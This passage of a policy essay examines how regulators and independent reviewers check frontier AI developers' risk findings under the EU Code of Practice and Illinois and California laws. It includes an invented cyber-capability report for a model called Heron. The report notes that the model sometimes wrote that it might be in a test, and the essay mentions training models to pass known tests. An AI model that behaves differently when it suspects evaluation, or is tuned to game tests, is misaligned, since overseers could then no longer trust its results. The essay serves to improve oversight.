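The Commission could also receive many of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models. They had assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 developers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ mark within a few years. They suggested either raising the mark or creating a fast way to contest the presumption, and also increasing the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Raising the mark seems the better first step, because if most models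 above it are harmless, officials will read the same good argument hundreds of times and may start to read it less carefully.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Developers can meet the systemic-risk duties by following the Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways.

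A developer that signs must define measurable levels of risk for each main danger, including at least one level that its model has not reached. It must then add a safety margin for weaknesses in its assessment, such as tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability. One of the Code's examples is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which gives developers a reason to find out how often their earlier findings were right. Developers may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable, and they must explain that finding in a report to the AI Office. The report includes:

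- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- all relevant test results, with an account of how testers drew out the model's abilities and, where possible, a comparison with human scores
- at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part.

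Checking the random samples is useful and takes little effort. Someone who reads five failed attempts has a good chance of noticing whether the model couldn't do the task, refused to try, or couldn't open a file because of a software fault.

The AI Office must have the report by the day of release. If it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as an interim version already contains the justification. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply, so officials read about a decision the company has already made public. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to update the report when something materially undermines the justification. They must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one is less than a month away.

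Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It must score no higher than the earlier model on suitable benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must see no new route to harm. This exception means scarce reviewers don't have to repeat their work for every small update.

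The exception could also let risk build up through a series of small improvements. The Code limits this by requiring the earlier model to have gone through the full assessment, unless that model was already on sale when the Code came out. But it isn't entirely clear whether a model that used the exception counts as having gone through the full assessment. If it does, one outside evaluation could cover a long chain of slightly stronger models.

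The second exception applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own finding. The European think tank interface had proposed such a search, lasting four weeks, as the only exception. A developer could still attract no applicants by offering too little time or access for testing, although the Code requires it to offer enough of both and suggests that 20 business days is enough for most tests.

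After release, the developer must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. METR accepted much weaker terms for its May 2026 review, which Anthropic had the right to block.

### What the Commission can do about a weak finding

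The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it will evaluate models. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's employees have, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can also make the developer turn off logging, so that the developer can't learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

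The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with an AI provider during at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert but must give reasons.

If the Commission reaches preliminary findings against a developer, the developer has at least 21 days to respond before it can be fined. In urgent cases the Commission can act sooner and keep a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. Of the reviewers covered here, the Commission comes closest to having all the powers it needs, because it can read the developer's reasons, test the model and stop a release.

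The European Commission has to decide what to investigate. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain to the Commission if they think the developer has broken the rules, but they are more likely to notice missing technical documents than a weapons capability that the developer didn't test for. An official who reads the developer's report is better placed to notice the missing test, so it matters how many staff the Commission has to read these reports.

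### What an Illinois auditor will check

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither state requires an independent audit. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, adds that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, and that in California only the attorney general can seek civil penalties. Members of the public who think a developer's finding is unjustified therefore can't go to court as easily as opponents of a US road or pipeline can.

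Illinois goes further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act defines a large developer as one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

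When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of such risks and the results. It must also justify any material change to its framework and any passage it cuts from a published document, but the Act does not require it to justify a finding that the risk is low. A decent summary would include some reasons, but a developer could probably comply with a few sentences.

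From 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits of "model risks and mitigations", while Latham & Watkins describes a narrower check on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. The statute supports Latham & Watkins's description, since it requires an "audit of compliance" and a report covering compliance, any material deviations and the company's internal controls.

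Suppose a developer's framework promises that three biologists will review every bioweapons test before a model is released. The auditor can read the minutes to confirm that the biologists met. The developer has kept its promise even if they called an alarming result reassuring, and the auditor doesn't have to decide whether their conclusion was right.

The auditor can reach the finding itself only because the section it checks also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. This rule should catch a developer that hides a bad result, but it is much less likely to catch one that publishes the result and draws a weak conclusion from it.

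The legislators may have wanted broader audits. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own law only if the rule requires independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" that are at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. This condition would be odd if the state's own auditors were supposed to ignore the assessment. The law doesn't settle the question, and no auditor has started work yet.

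If the narrower reading is right, developers have a reason to write vague frameworks, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework and a promise like "we will consult appropriate experts" is hard to break. The fines are also small. The $1 million maximum for a first violation is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Publicity is probably the bigger deterrent, because the company has to publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

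On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, it probably can't replace the Illinois duties.

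### California's optional reviewers

California's approach is nearly the opposite of Illinois's. It plans for reviewers who can judge the risk itself, but does not require anyone to hire them. Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency has until January 2028 to set rules for designating "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines these as AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of a system or model. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

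SB 813 expressly states that it doesn't require any developer to have an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, presents the law as proof that California is leading in assessing AI risks.

Developers may still volunteer for an audit, because one that followed the state's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. A cautious company might pay for an audit in advance for this reason, but a careless one might look for a lenient auditor. Developers could also use the two states' laws together, by choosing a California-designated auditor for the audit Illinois requires and asking it to judge the risk findings as well as compliance.

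### A reasoned finding for an invented model

A good negative finding can be short, and a developer writing one can start from the sample safety framework that METR (2025) has released. Anyone can copy the framework, which has sections on risk levels, testing standards and model reports.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model called Heron. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can break into the network of a typical medium-sized company, without human help, in at least 5% of attempts. A bare finding might read, "Extensive expert testing showed that Heron gives cyberattackers no meaningful uplift." A finding that includes the reasons could be short enough to fit in a table.

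| Part | What it could contain |
|---|---|
| Threshold | "Heron would reach the threshold if it broke into at least 5% of our simulated company networks. We set this figure before testing began." |
| Evidence | "Heron attacked 90 different networks once each and broke into none. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is 3.3%." |
| Effort to draw out ability | "We tested a version that does not refuse requests. Four engineers spent 25 days improving its tools and instructions on separate practice networks. Giving it three times as long on 20 of the 90 networks made no difference." |
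| Result that would have changed the answer | "One success in the 90 attempts. The upper bound would then have been 5.2%." |
| Remaining uncertainty | "In 14 attempts, Heron wrote that it might be in a test. Without those attempts the bound is 3.9%. Some real companies have weaker defences than our networks. We did not test how much Heron helps a skilled human attacker, and this finding does not cover that." |
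| Reviewer's statement | "I chose 20 networks that the developer had not seen, and Heron broke into none. I also read 30 of the 90 test records, picked at random. The reasons support the finding, and I think it is correct for attacks without human help." |

An outsider can challenge almost every line of this, for example by recalculating the 3.3%, asking why the threshold is 5% instead of 1%, or objecting that a criminal group would spend longer than 25 days on its tools. With only the bare finding, readers would have just the word "meaningful" to question.

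Developers most often leave out the fourth line, which states the test result that would have led them to a different conclusion. The EU's Code calls for something similar, the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. But a developer could respond by describing a future change, such as giving the model new tools, without stating any such test result.

The number of networks also matters. With only 50, the upper bound would have been 5.8% even with no successes, too high for the developer to have made the finding.

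The reviewer makes two judgements, one about the reasons and one about the finding. METR's May 2026 review shows why both are useful, because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. The reviewer also declines to extend the finding to human attackers who use Heron as an assistant, which may be the bigger danger. People who read only the finding would probably assume that the developer had tested for that danger.

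Cost is a weak reason not to write all this down. The 90 simulated networks are expensive, but someone who has the results can describe them in an afternoon. The Code also lets small and medium-sized developers give less detail.

Secrecy is a better objection, particularly for biological weapons. But the table contains no attack methods, and a developer could publish the threshold and the number of attempts and successes without describing the tasks. Reviewers can see the rest, because the AI Office receives unredacted reports unless national security law requires redactions. Illinois auditors also get unredacted versions, although developers may make them read on site and restrict note-taking. Those restrictions protect secrets but will slow down anyone comparing distant sections of a long report.

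### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Developers select and pay their own auditors in Illinois, and may do the same under California's SB 813. Both states forbid payments that depend on the result, so a developer can't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a friendlier auditor the next year. Illinois also bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, though this presumably doesn't cover an auditor's hope of another contract.

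Official approval of reviewers would help discourage lenient reports. interface wanted the AI Office to run an accreditation scheme, and California will be able to suspend a designated organisation for conflicts of interest or poor work. An auditor with several clients would then lose more by being suspended for a lenient report than by losing one contract. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill's January version would have created a new state commission for AI standards and safety. The final law gives the work to an existing agency, which is cheaper, but the agency's staff will need to know enough about AI to recognise a bad audit.

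A regulator could also assign the reviewer and bill the developer. Illinois already has part of this arrangement, because large developers must pay their share of the state's cost of administering the Act. But regulators can also be too close to an industry, or too hostile to it. Publishing the reviewer's full statement would help if the regulator is too close. The European rule that lets a provider object to an expert, with reasons, seems a fair protection if the regulator is too hostile.

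Strict independence rules worsen the shortage of reviewers. The people best able to test a frontier model have often worked for a company that makes one, and METR was already struggling to hire enough researchers. Interface argues that a default duty creates dependable demand, which gives new organisations a reason to enter the field. This is plausible, but it will take a few years. Until then, a rule that disqualifies anyone with a recent contract with any developer could leave only reviewers who know too little. It seems better to require reviewers to publish their links to developers, and to exclude only those who have recently worked for the company under review.

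The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety processes but can't replace them, partly because internal teams know their systems well. That is true, and it is a good reason to let reviewers question the internal team, but it is a weak reason to rely on that team's conclusion alone.

### Which findings to review, and when

Reviewers don't need to check every finding. Suppose a developer releases six models a year and makes a finding for each model about each of the four dangers the Code names: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If reviewers have time for six of those 24 findings and pick them at random, each finding has a 25% chance of review. If three of the 24 are weak, there is about a 60% chance that the reviewers pick at least one of the three.

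If a weak finding saves a developer $1 million in testing and has a 25% chance of being reviewed, the developer comes out ahead on average unless being caught costs more than $4 million. The highest fine in Illinois is $3 million, even for a repeated violation, so publicity or a delayed release would have to cost the developer more than another $1 million to make the weak finding a losing bet.

A random sample also protects poorly against a single disaster, because the finding that mattered could be one of the 18 that nobody read. Reviewers should therefore check every finding about a developer's most capable model and sample the rest. The Code makes roughly this distinction in its exception for similarly safe models. But the developer decides whether a model qualifies, so reviewers should also sample claims to the exception.

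An annual audit, as in Illinois, comes too late for many models. A developer could release one in February and replace it in June, before the audit begins. Review before release avoids this problem, but a review of twenty business days would take longer than the gap between some recent releases. Evaluators could start on an early version while the developer finishes training the model, then spend the last few days checking whether the final version is more capable.

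Even a review before release comes too late for some risks, because companies use new models internally first. Illinois at least requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The hardest choice is whether to let the reviewer delay a release. A reviewer who lacks this power can only complain about a serious mistake, but an overcautious reviewer could use it to hold up a safe and helpful model while competitors carry on. Deadlines would limit the delay. A law could give the reviewer four weeks to object in writing and the regulator two more weeks to decide, after which the developer could go ahead if it had heard nothing. Only an official could then stop the release, and that official would have to give reasons and could be challenged in court. The Commission's emergency power is narrower because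 it requires signs that the developer has broken the law, and a careful developer can make an honest mistake without doing so.

### Developers who would rather not look

Stricter review can give developers another reason not to search hard for dangers. If every alarming result goes to a regulator and may end up in a lawsuit, a company's lawyers might prefer that the company not run the test.

The Code deals with this better than the state laws do. Signatories must use the best available methods to draw out a model's abilities, with at least as much effort as they would expect from people trying to misuse it. They must also run open-ended tests to look for unexpected behaviour. In Illinois, a developer mostly chooses its own tests and can pass its audit by running only the tests it promised, even if it promised few.

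Outsiders with access to the released model provide a second check. A developer that skips a test knows that an independent evaluator may run it a month later and publish the result, which would be more embarrassing than if the developer had found the problem first.

Employees may be the only people who know that a company decided not to run a test. Illinois requires large developers to let staff who work on safety risks report concerns anonymously. Developers must tell those who report what they are doing about the concerns every month, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code wanted the AI Office to open its own channel for whistleblowers because they thought existing European protections were too limited. An employee is more likely to be believed if the company has published a finding like Heron's, because they can point to the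 untrue sentence.
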